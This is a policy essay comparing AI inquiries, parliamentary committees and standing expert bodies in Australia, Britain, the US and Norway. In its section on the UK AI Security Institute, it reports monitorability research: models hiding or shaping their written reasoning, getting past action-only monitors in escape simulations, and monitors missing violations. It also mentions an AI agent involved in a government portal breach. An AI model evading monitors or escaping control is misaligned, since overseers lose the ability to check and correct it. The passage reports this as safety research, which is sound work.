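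The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out in late November with 46 recommendations, after ministers had taken the main decision. It is most useful on how the new rules might work. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR roughly this level of access. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' safety institutes. Australia would not have to send inspectors overseas, but it would depend on how good those institutes were and how much access they had.

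The members also wanted to bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it was required to report, although regulators could still investigate independently. People are more likely to report their own mistakes if the report can't be used against them. The risk is that a company could make something serious harder to punish by disclosing it.

Other parts of the report look unfinished. It recommends licences for large data centres without settling who would need one or who would issue it. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the committee's support for public computing facilities but complained that the committee had not said how to pay for them. The Academy suggested a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. With another three months, the committee might have dealt with questions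 like these.

It also recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Parliament's audit committee had made a similar proposal in early 2025, for a statutory joint committee to provide "effective and continuous" oversight (Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*). A select committee ends when it has reported, so the members who spent the autumn of 2026 learning about frontier AI will have no formal role when the bill arrives. Germany lost the use of its trained MPs' knowledge in the same way after 2020. A standing committee would still consist of politicians with other duties, unlike Australia's Climate Change Authority, which gives expert advice on emissions. But it could question the new regulator every year about its findings.

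### A royal commission in South Australia

South Australia has set up a royal commission on AI. Its task is to advise on future policy, as New Zealand's royal commission on genetic modification did, whereas most royal commissions investigate something that has gone wrong. Premier Peter Malinauskas announced it in early August 2026. It began work on 1 October with a budget of up to A$3 million and a deadline of 1 July 2027, and nine months is quick for a royal commission. Malinauskas said there was "no point mucking about" given the speed of the technology (Information Age).

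The panel has three members. Iain Ross, the chair, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who ran the national workplace tribunal for more than a decade. Malinauskas chose Ross because the premier expects the future of work to be one of the main subjects. Kate Pounder used to lead the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. Christopher Manning directed Stanford University's AI laboratory from 2018 to 2025 and is a partner in an investment firm. The members know far more about AI than those of a typical inquiry, but two have close links to the industry and none is known mainly as a critic. The state government also has an interest in the outcome because it recently signed an agreement with OpenAI to attract investment and develop skills.

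The commissioners must look at productivity, jobs, schools and universities, public services including health, and the laws needed for safe and responsible use. They cannot look at national security, cybersecurity, financial stability, critical national infrastructure or copyright, which are mainly federal responsibilities. Data centres are also outside their remit, although, as Mondaq pointed out, the government had earlier said the inquiry would consider AI infrastructure and its energy and water use.

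| | Senate committee | Joint committee | Rapid review | South Australian royal commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up | March 2024 | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Reported | November 2024 (8 months) | Letter in October 2026, report in November (about 3 months) | November 2026 (under 7 weeks) | Due by July 2027 (9 months) |
| Members | Senators | MPs and senators | Officials | Three specialists |
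| Evidence | Could summon witnesses within Australia | Could summon witnesses within Australia | The government's own systems and staff | Can summon witnesses under state law |
| Government's reply | April 2026, main advice not followed | None yet to the final report | All 18 recommendations accepted | |
| Law by December 2026 | None | None, bill expected in 2027 | None | |

### What a state can settle

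A state government runs schools and hospitals and employs many people, so it can decide whether a teacher may use AI to mark essays, what a hospital must check before it buys a diagnostic tool, and when an official has to explain a decision that software helped to make. These questions affect far more South Australians day to day than OpenAI's safety tests do, and no federal inquiry is likely to answer them in detail. The royal commission seems well suited to them, and the government has said it will not delay any state rules on AI while the commissioners work.

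The commissioners can settle very little about frontier AI itself. None of the largest developers is based in South Australia, and its market is so small that a company could leave it without much loss. California, also a state, passed a law that the largest developers have to obey, but many of them are based there. The federal parliament should also have a bill before it by the time the commissioners report, and separate safety rules for one state would add little.

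States have some say over where companies build data centres. The joint committee expects the states' planning systems to keep a role under national standards, and AI companies need land, electricity and water wherever they build. A state could attach conditions to its approval, such as computing time for local researchers. This power is probably South Australia's strongest bargaining position with a frontier developer, but the commissioners may not examine it. A Senate committee has been looking at data centres since May (Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026)), and so has a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales, but neither has the job of working out what South Australia should ask for.

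Excluding cybersecurity leaves another gap. The hack that OpenAI reported within 48 hours was of a state government, and South Australia's agencies also run their own websites. The state could require AI suppliers to report incidents as a condition of their contracts, but that would not cover an agent like the one in the Medicare portal, which was not operating under any contract. It was there because someone in another country had asked it a question about medical spending.

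## How often inquiries and committees change policy

In April 2026 the Australian government declined the main advice of one AI committee, and seven months later it adopted much of what another had recommended. Two cases can't show which outcome is more common, but auditors and political scientists have counted many more, mostly in Britain and Norway. In the British counts, ministers accepted about 40% to 60% of recommendations. This acceptance rate is a weak measure of influence, because easy recommendations raise it and ministers might have done some of these things anyway.

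### Forty months and £239 million

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) covered 26 British inquiries that had reported since 2005. On average they took 40 months from announcement to final report, and together they cost at least £239 million. Lawyers were the largest expense in the ten inquiries the report examined more closely. The cheapest of these, the Harris Review of deaths in custody, cost £0.2 million, and the most expensive, on alleged abuses by British soldiers in Iraq, cost £24.9 million.

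On average the ten inquiries spent 40% of their time on hearings and 45% on producing the report. The report takes so long partly because a statutory inquiry must send a warning letter to anyone it plans to criticise significantly and give them a chance to reply. The chair of the inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire's hospitals estimated that these letters added six months.

Legal powers do not necessarily make an inquiry slow. The six statutory inquiries in the sample averaged 33 months and the four non-statutory ones averaged 40, although the seven-year Iraq Inquiry accounts for the difference. The Leveson Inquiry into the press reported in 16 months, even though it had full powers to compel evidence and heard 337 witnesses.

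The National Audit Office also compared the ten government-funded inquiries with ten select committee inquiries. Where figures were available, the government-funded inquiries heard 200 witnesses on average and considered about 52,000 documents, against 17 witnesses and 74 documents for the committees. The London committee that questioned eleven witnesses about AI in one afternoon was therefore working at a normal scale for a committee. A committee can write a good policy report from 74 documents, but it could not work out from them what a developer knew about a model before releasing it, which is the kind of question that leads inquiries to collect thousands of documents.

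### What ministers accept

Eight of the ten inquiries made recommendations, 620 in all. The auditors estimated that the government accepted 45% of them outright and another 33% partly, in principle or subject to wider reform. It explicitly rejected only 7% and gave no clear response to the other 15%.

The results behind these averages varied widely between inquiries. Nearly all the rejected and unanswered recommendations came from two of the eight, the Leveson Inquiry and the Harris Review.

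| Government's response | Leveson and Harris | The six others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 45 | 236 |
| Accepted partly, in principle or subject to wider reform | 30 | 173 |
| Rejected | 33 | 10 |
| No clear response | 92 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 420 |

Leveson had to consider how the press should be regulated, and Harris how to prevent future deaths, so both inquiries were closer to a technology inquiry than to an investigation of one soldier's or one hospital's conduct. But the Mid Staffordshire inquiry also examined regulators, and ministers accepted 201 of its 290 recommendations. The response to Leveson is more likely explained by the power of the private industry he examined. Ministers run the hospitals and can instruct them, but they would have had to confront the newspapers. Leveson also addressed some of his advice to newspapers and the police, so a missing reply from ministers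 is weaker evidence of failure. An inquiry into AI companies would face much the same difficulty as Leveson.

A government may also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. For four of the eight inquiries, the auditors could readily find out what had happened to each recommendation. Nobody in government or Parliament had the job of keeping track.

Government promises to act on recommendations can lapse, as happened with Parliament's own advice on inquiries. In March 2014 a House of Lords committee made 33 recommendations on the law and practice of public inquiries. Ministers rejected a central inquiries unit but promised to improve the existing support, including by publishing guidance for the people who run inquiries. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that the government had kept none of the promises it checked, and that the guidance, drafted in 2012, was still unpublished.

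The Lords appointed another committee in January 2024 to review the first one's report. UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024) lists the committee's main requests, including a timescale for each inquiry and a parliamentary committee to monitor what ministers do with the results. The government replied after almost five months. In UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), the chair, Lord Norton, said the government had agreed with all the principal recommendations, though he had reservations about the detail. In April 2025 he told the Lords that governments often accept an inquiry's recommendations but that "there is no means of ensuring that recommendations are acted on", Civil Service World reported.

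### Counting what committees achieve

The best-known count for select committees is *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London. They studied seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. They coded each recommendation by the size of the change it proposed, how the government replied, and whether the government later carried it out. Ministers accepted about 40% of recommendations, at least in part, and carried out a similar proportion. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for large ones, but about a third of those for significant policy change succeeded.

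That is a higher success rate than many critics of committees would expect. Caygill cites an older study of environmental policy, by Hawes in 1993, that put acceptance at 60%. Caygill also cites a more discouraging 2009 study by Tolley of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which asked for a comprehensive AI law in 2026. Tolley found that the government mostly did not consider the committee's views when drafting legislation, and that the committee could not stop bills from passing.

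A committee's acceptance rate depends heavily on what it asks for. It can raise the rate by recommending that a department "continue to monitor" something the department already monitors, or by splitting a request that ministers are likely to accept into five. If ministers accept nine minor recommendations and reject a proposed regulator, the rate is 90%, but the committee has failed to get what it most wanted.

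Russell and Benton thought that counting recommendations also misses much of what committees do. Ministers may reject an idea and adopt it years later, when a new minister arrives or the political risk has passed. Committees also influence decisions before they are made, without issuing a recommendation, because officials who expect to be questioned in public will drop a plan they could not defend. Russell and Benton learned about this influence from interviews, including with officials, who had less reason than the MPs to exaggerate it. Its size is still hard to estimate, and a defender of committees could use it to explain away almost any failure.

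The Australian Senate's 2024 report on AI shows how a recommendation's apparent success can depend on when it is assessed. A researcher assessing the report in April 2026 would have recorded its main recommendation, an AI law, as a failure. By November the government had promised a law, so the same recommendation would have looked like a delayed success, whether or not the report had influenced the government's decision.

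### Blame and delay

People often suspect that ministers appoint inquiries to escape blame or delay a decision. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan has tested the first suspicion in two ways. *If They Get It Right* (2006) used an experiment to examine whether appointing an inquiry changes how much responsibility the public assigns to the politician who appoints it, and how strongly the inquiry's report affects the public's view. But ministers may appoint inquiries hoping to deflect blame even if this doesn't work, so their own decisions are better evidence of their motives.

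That evidence comes from his later study, *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), which used British data to model when governments appoint an inquiry after a crisis. Short-term concerns about blame strongly influenced the choice, as did media attention and the government's popularity. These findings suggest that ministers do not decide solely on how much there is to learn.

However, a minister who wants to avoid blame and is likely to be found at fault has a reason to refuse an inquiry. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, a review of this research, points out that a public and independent inquiry is a risk to anyone it might implicate. In the audit office's sample, between four and nine years passed from the first incident to the announcement of an inquiry. Police investigations and inquests explain some of that time, but the figures suggest that a government that wants to delay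 can do so without appointing an inquiry.

The suspicion about delay has been tested less, but it is more relevant to new technology, where there may be nobody to blame yet. *Advisory Commissions, Academic Expertise and Democratic Legitimacy* (Christensen and Holst, 2017) discusses a large Danish study from 2009, which concluded that Danish governments had stopped appointing commissions routinely and now did so when it suited them. They might want to delay a decision, or a minister might want support for a reform. Governor Newsom's expert group in California helped him to sign a law, although it had looked at first like a way to postpone the subject.

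### More professors, fewer commissions

Norway has unusually good records of who sits on its advisory commissions. *Expertisation or greater representation* (Christensen and Hesstvedt, 2018) draws on more than 1,500 commission reports from 1972 to 2016. It excludes commissions that mainly drafted legal texts and sorts the nearly 10,000 members of the rest by employer. Academics made up 7% of members in the 1970s and 26% in the latest decade. The share of civil servants fell from 40–50% to around 30%. The share of interest groups, such as trade unions and business associations, was fairly stable until the late 1990s, then fell to 16%.

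Commissions also became much rarer, with the average falling from 45 reports a year in the 1970s to 12 a year from 2012 to 2016. As a result, interest groups lost more than half their seats, even though their share of seats changed little. Academics gained seats even though there were fewer commissions.

Christensen and Holst looked in more detail at 80 commissions on economic policy. After 1990, academics chaired more than half of them. The reports also looked more academic, with nearly 60 citations per 100 pages after 2000, up from about 15 in the 1970s and 1980s. Politicians almost disappeared, sitting on only one economic commission after 2000.

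Throughout the period, civil servants rather than professors dominated the secretariats, which gather the data and write much of the text. After 2000, nearly two thirds of the secretaries came from the finance ministry. In a separate study of more than 400 commissions, with 26 interviews, Hesstvedt and Christensen found that politicians exercise control at the start, by setting the terms of reference and choosing the experts, and seldom intervene later, perhaps because they do not need to.

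Members can have party loyalties too. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 commission members against lists of candidates in Norwegian elections and concluded that the commissions were more partisan than researchers had assumed. A professor who once stood for a local council as a party's candidate can still give honest advice, but listing her only as an academic omits something the public might want to know. On German study commissions, the public can see which party chose each expert.

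Whether the rise of academics is good for democracy depends on what one wants from democracy, and Christensen and Holst do not choose one answer. People who want citizens involved at every stage of policy have more reason to object than those who think voters' main job is to choose and replace their leaders. The rise of academics also looks worse to people who see democracy as adding up preferences than to those who value careful argument before a vote. It is more troubling for people who value democracy because it treats people as equals than for those who value it because it tends to produce good decisions.

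For AI, the objection is strongest when a panel has to say how much risk a country should accept, because that is not a technical question. A commission can reduce the problem by setting out several options and leaving the choice to parliament, as long as its civil service secretaries don't narrow the options first.

### Cause and coincidence

None of these counts can show that a report caused a policy. Ministers often ask for advice on something they already plan to do and choose advisers likely to approve. The report and the government may also both be reacting to the same scandal. Christensen and Hesstvedt warn that a seat on a commission is not the same as influence on policy, though it is hard to have influence without access.

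A more promising test is whether governments use reports from commissions their political opponents appointed. Christensen and Hesstvedt's *The Political Dynamics of Expert Group Influence* applies this test to citations in Norwegian white papers. If left-wing governments cite right-wing governments' commissions as readily as their own, the commissions probably offer something besides political cover. Even then, a ministry may cite a report to justify a decision it had already made, so detailed cases, such as the American security commission's influence on the Pentagon's AI centre, are often better evidence than citation counts.

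### From past failures to future technology

Most of the inquiries behind the British figures on length and cost investigated something that had gone wrong. They had to establish what happened and who was responsible, and often to hear from victims. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders 2024) describes a newer view that social healing is one of an inquiry's core functions, which acceptance rates can't measure. A panel on the future of AI has fewer people to criticise and so fewer warning letters to send. Forty months is therefore much too pessimistic a forecast for such a panel, and the Swedish and Californian panels finished within a year. Writing the report may still be slow if the members disagree, but the inquiry into deaths at Morecambe Bay's hospitals produced its report in 22 days.

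Large changes succeed less often than small ones because money, parliamentary time and political support are hard to find. This probably applies to AI too, since a new AI regulator needs all three. A success rate of a third is still only a rough guide, because the committees Russell and Benton studied mostly examined established policies. A recommendation about an established policy may still be useful if it takes five years to succeed, but one about AI may by then concern models that nobody uses.

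The Norwegian commissions are the closest in purpose to an AI commission because they prepared future policy, but commissions in other countries may develop differently. *Experts in governance* (Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,700 commissions in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland between 1971 and 2018, and found that the role of academics had developed differently in each country. Sweden, for example, moved mainly towards inquiries by a single investigator, often a judge or civil servant. Because four similar neighbours differ this much, Norway's figures can't be used to predict who would sit on an AI commission in Canberra or London.

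The research on blame will matter more as AI causes more accidents. Australia's government had its own officials review the Medicare breach and withheld their full report. National security may have justified this, but a government worried about blame would have done the same.

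## Standing expert bodies without a statutory target

The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress for 23 years, and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution advised British governments for 41. Unlike temporary inquiries, both could return to a subject when the facts changed. Both had good reputations, yet politicians closed each of them within a year of a change of power. Britain's much younger AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models before companies release them. None of the three was given a statutory target to measure the government against, such as Britain's climate advisers have, so politicians could choose not to act on their advice without visibly missing a target.

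### Independent advice for Congress

In the 1960s members of Congress had to vote on moon rockets, supersonic airliners and missile defences, and they got much of their information from the president's agencies. Kunkle (1995) concludes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the wish for independent advice was the main reason Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment. The idea of "technology assessment", studying a technology's wanted and unwanted effects before deciding what to do about it, came from worries about the environment.

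Some critics called this "technology harassment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told a House subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology. Some members of Congress also feared that the office would start making policy for them. Its sponsors promised that it would only supply information. The act creating the office became law in October 1972.

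As a result, Kunkle argues, it mostly answered questions from Congress and never became an independent early-warning system. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to change that by drawing up the office's own list of priorities, including technology's effect on jobs. But he underestimated how firmly Congress wanted an office that served its committees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*.

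### How the office made a study

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and federal agencies had to supply information on request, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains. None of the American, Swedish or Californian expert panels on AI had comparable powers over private companies.

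The chair of any congressional committee could ask the Office of Technology Assessment for a study, and usually did so together with the committee's senior member from the other party. The office's document *The Assessment Process* describes the next steps. Staff checked that they had the resources and that interest in the study was broad and bipartisan, and then the office's board decided whether to go ahead. For each major study, the office assembled a panel of experts and representatives of affected groups, which met two or three times and criticised the drafts. The board authorised publication after an outside review.

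The office sought a wide range of views from its panels without asking them to agree, and took responsibility for the conclusions itself. Its reports gave Congress options, with the arguments for and against each, rather than telling it what to do. This approach suits advanced AI because experts disagree so much about it. The drawback is that nobody could later count how many recommendations Congress had accepted.

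A full assessment took one to two years. The office had about 200 staff, two thirds of them researchers, and hired about 40% of the researchers temporarily for particular studies. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, or about 34 a year. At the 1995 budget, that is roughly $600,000 per publication. Many were short background papers, so a full assessment probably cost much more.

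### Medicine and missile defence

One of the office's most influential reports, published in 1978, examined how people determine whether medical technologies are safe and effective. It cited an estimate that controlled trials had shown only 10 to 20% of medical procedures to be effective. The figure was rough, but it was a strong argument for testing treatments systematically. *Office of Technology Assessment Health Program*, a history of this work, describes how the office's health reports became known in much of the world and influenced the development of health technology assessment. Many countries now use such assessments to decide which treatments to pay for.

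A 1984 paper on missile defence caused the office far more trouble. In it, the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, examined President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of putting the political aim of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. The office's director asked three other analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage complained that these reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence.

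Carter's main conclusion has held up, since the United States has never built a shield that could stop a large Soviet or Russian attack. But in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office for its work on the subject. An advisory body that contradicts a president's favourite project can lose supporters it will need later, even if it is right.

### Too slow, biased or unnecessary

Supporters and opponents both complained most often that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, said its reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders replied that staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful.

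The complaint was fair, even though the briefings must have helped. It would be more serious for AI, because a two-year assessment begun in early 2024 would have come out after the technology had changed almost completely.

The charge of bias is harder to judge. Half the board's voting members were Republicans, and the board reviewed all major studies before release. Even the Heritage Foundation praised the office's independence and quality controls in a paper that also attacked its work on missile defence. However, Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, so they chaired the House committees that could request studies. Some Republicans thought the office gave a scientific gloss to liberal ideas.

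Richard Sclove made a different criticism in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. He argued that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because anyone who decides which effects of a technology to study has already made a value judgement. A body that tests whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon, but does not study how employers use the model, has also judged which effects matter, even if every test is sound.

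### Closure by budget

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and, wanting a smaller government, removed the Office of Technology Assessment's funding in 1995. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible, argued that other agencies could do the same work, though he also said the office had "done a good job". A fellow Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million instead of $22 million, but the plan did not become law. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, objected that the agencies expected to take over lacked the scientists or the time.

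The closure saved very little compared with what Congress spent on technology. The office did good work and had a balanced board but was closed anyway, probably because few of its users would fight for it. Committee chairs had benefited most from its studies, and the Democrats lost those posts in January 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) records members' proposals from 2003 and 2004 to restore the funding or create a replacement. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. The memory of bias seems to have been one of the main obstacles among Republicans.

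The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 announced plans to expand its science and technology staff from 49 to 140. It now aims to finish each assessment within 12 months, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliaments' technology advisers. Several of those advisers took OTA as a model.

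### A royal commission that stayed for 41 years

Most royal commissions report once and dissolve, but the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, appointed in 1970, wrote 33 reports. According to Fisher's *The Enigma of Expertise*, its remit included "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". It could choose its own subjects, and ministers could also request studies. Its part-time members included scientists, lawyers and economists, and they relied on invited evidence and visits.

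The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's 1976 report on nuclear power advised against a large nuclear programme until someone had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that Britain could contain long-lived radioactive waste safely. This was unwelcome to the government, which was planning more reactors. Sir Brian Flowers, who chaired the study, was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the industry because he was a nuclear physicist and sat on the board of the UK's Atomic Energy Authority.

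Ministers accepted that Britain needed a policy on nuclear waste, and in 1982 the nuclear industry set up a company to dispose of it. But Margaret Thatcher's government had already announced a programme of about ten reactors in 1979, without meeting Flowers's condition. Britain built only one of them, mainly because of the cost. When ministers returned to nuclear power in the 2000s, thirty years after the report, they did ask whether effective arrangements for the waste would exist, and decided that they would. The commission's question had become a normal part of the decision, although Britain still has no deep underground store.

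Another report from 1976 shows the delay more clearly. The commission noticed that a factory could reduce air pollution by putting the same waste into a river or the ground, and it wanted one inspectorate to consider air, water and land together. The government took almost seven years to reply and did not accept the idea. But it created a combined inspectorate in 1987, and Parliament put the integrated approach into law in 1990.

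In 1983 the commission recommended lead-free petrol, and ministers agreed on the day the report came out. Campaigners had already made lead a public issue, so the government had a political reason to move quickly.

### How ideas gain influence

Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer and former member of the commission, wrote the fullest account of it in *Knowledge, Policy, and Expertise* (2015). She compares several explanations of how advice affects policy. Experts may supply facts that ministers act on, or give ministers cover for a decision they have already made. They may also gradually change how officials and the public think about a problem, or work out with officials which questions science can answer and which are political. According to Fisher, Owens finds a combination of the last two most promising. She also stresses that the same committee can play several roles.

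Owens cautiously concludes that the commission's advice often displeased governments but could eventually influence them. As a former member, she has reason to see influence where an outsider might see coincidence. Such slow influence is also as hard to measure as the kind Russell and Benton found in their study of select committees. The integrated inspectorate is still good evidence of influence, because the commission described it in detail long before the government wanted it.

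The coalition government elected in 2010 closed the commission in 2011, during the same reduction in public bodies that threatened the embryo regulator, the HFEA. Ministers argued that many others now gave advice on the environment. They did not need Parliament's consent, because the commission had been created by royal warrant rather than by an act. Like New Zealand's Bioethics Council, it licensed nothing, so ministers did not have to find anyone to take over its duties.

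In 2000 the commission called for a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, which ministers adopted as an aim in 2003. Parliament set a stricter target in 2008 and gave a different body the job of monitoring progress towards it. The commission never had such a job, so a government could ignore one of its reports and wait for the next, which would be on another subject.

An adviser on AI could not rely on its recommendations being adopted many years later. A 1976 recommendation on air pollution still made sense in 1990 because factories still had to put their waste into air, water or land. Few detailed recommendations about AI models from 2012 would be worth adopting in 2026.

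### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute began as a government taskforce in 2023, with £100 million. In a speech that October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wanted expertise inside government because only the companies developing advanced AI were testing whether it was safe, and because he did not see how Parliament could write sensible laws about something nobody fully understood (Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*). The institute was therefore partly an alternative to early legislation.

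The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. Its job was to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament did not vote on this change, because no statute defines what the institute does. Ministers could narrow its work again, or close the institute, without a vote.

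By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The institute's budget is therefore around $80 million, perhaps twice what the Office of Technology Assessment had in 1995 after adjusting for inflation, though that office covered subjects from farming to space and the institute studies one technology.

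The institute still tests models only by voluntary agreement. It cannot stop a release, as its director told MPs in October 2026. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) proposed making the institute the regulator, but the Commons business committee later asked for a separate regulator.

### Testing with the developer's permission

A developer can have another model read an AI agent's actions, and often also the reasoning it writes as it works, to catch misbehavior. An AI system is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks catch its undesirable behavior.

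In May 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that monitoring was likely to become harder. It then tracked the problem while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in simulations where researchers told models to escape from a weakly secured environment, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

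The tests were designed to bring out what models can do if they have a reason to escape. They don't show that models in everyday use are trying to. But developers have had real incidents, and the institute acknowledges one during its own testing. An outsider who saw only finished products could not have collected this evidence before release. The institute also updated its May warning within seven months.

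One of the institute's earlier tests shows how a company can affect the results. The test used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by an earlier OpenAI model in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full written reasoning. The reasoning may have made bad actions look justified, but OpenAI did not explain the result or give the number of records.

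OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said that this made its tests less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A company may have good reasons to keep this data away from its competitors' models, but models from the same family may share blind spots, so the restriction mattered to the question the institute was trying to answer. An institute with legal powers could have insisted on using another monitor, under rules to protect the data.

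### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this. AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the possibility of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

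The directors also wrote in the letter that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. They added that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If that is right, a government that waits for clear proof before preparing may have little time to act.

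Burnham read passages from the letter to MPs on the Liaison Committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered the institute's help to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami, 10 Downing Street said.

The Office of Technology Assessment needed at least a year for a full study, while the AI Security Institute got a warning letter to the prime minister and the public within two days. The institute could act this quickly because its staff already knew the subject from three years of testing models. The letter was much shorter than an assessment and did not set out options in the same detail, but the two kinds of document can complement each other.

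The Cabinet committee can settle disputes between ministers and make departments work together. It does not give the institute new powers, and Burnham was still asking, not requiring, companies to be open with the institute. As with any Cabinet committee, a prime minister can dissolve it without asking Parliament.

The letter is limited evidence of the institute's independence. It was awkward for a government without an AI bill, because it cast doubt on safeguards that companies were applying voluntarily. But it also supported the international agreement that Burnham had been calling for since September, and he decided to publish it. A prime minister who wanted to reassure the public might have kept a similar letter private, and people outside government might never have known about it.

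### Norway's view from outside

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), an independent public body, has advised Norway's parliament and government since 1999. In December 2025 it published *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*, written with Norway's national human rights institution. The report examines what could happen by 2030 if companies or governments develop superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people.

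Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) did not try to predict whether this would happen. They described four futures, in which companies, states, a global body or nobody controls the technology, and considered what each would mean for human rights. They also set out the disagreement among experts. The combined forecast from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at most kinds of task by 2047, whereas others expected an explosion in AI capabilities much sooner.

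The Norwegian Board of Technology worked from published evidence, some of which was already old. Its report put the length of task that AI could complete in 2025 at about an hour, a figure from March of that year that newer models soon far exceeded. The report's four scenarios did not depend on that number, so Parliament could still use them to discuss who should control advanced AI, a question that tests of a model cannot answer. For a separate project on AGI, the Board planned workshops with the public as well as experts, so it can also involve people whom a government laboratory would rarely meet.

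### Access, speed and independence

| | Office of Technology Assessment | Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | AI Security Institute | Norwegian Board of Technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up | 1972 | 1970 | 2023 | 1999 |
| Mainly advises or advised | Congress | Ministers | Ministers | Parliament and government |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas through its board, and a right to federal agencies' information | Invited evidence and visits | Unreleased models, with companies' consent | Published research, experts and workshops |
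| Speed | One to two years for a full study | 33 reports in 41 years | Tests before release, and a letter published within a day | Yearly reports with the human rights institution |
| Who controlled subjects or publication | A board with equal numbers from both parties | The commission itself | Ministers can change its remit | The board itself |
| Outcome | Congress closed it in 1995 | Ministers closed it in 2011 | Still operating | Still operating |

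The Office of Technology Assessment had the strongest legal powers, but it could get a great deal of evidence without using them. Federal agencies funded or ran many of the programmes that Congress wanted to understand, and they had to answer Congress's questions. To study frontier AI, a British or Norwegian version of the office would need either powers over private companies or something to offer them in return for evidence.

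In return for access, the AI Security Institute can find dangerous weaknesses that a developer has missed, and companies operating in Britain benefit from a good relationship with its government. These incentives have given the institute better access than most public bodies have, but they also give it a reason to avoid offending the companies. A developer that disliked a published finding could give the institute less time or data for its next test.

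People also move between the companies and the government. In a House of Commons letter of September 2026, the chair of the science committee raised the case of Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. He did not run the institute, but it recruits from the same small group of experts. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help, but a complete ban on hiring from industry would leave the institute with few people who know how frontier models work.

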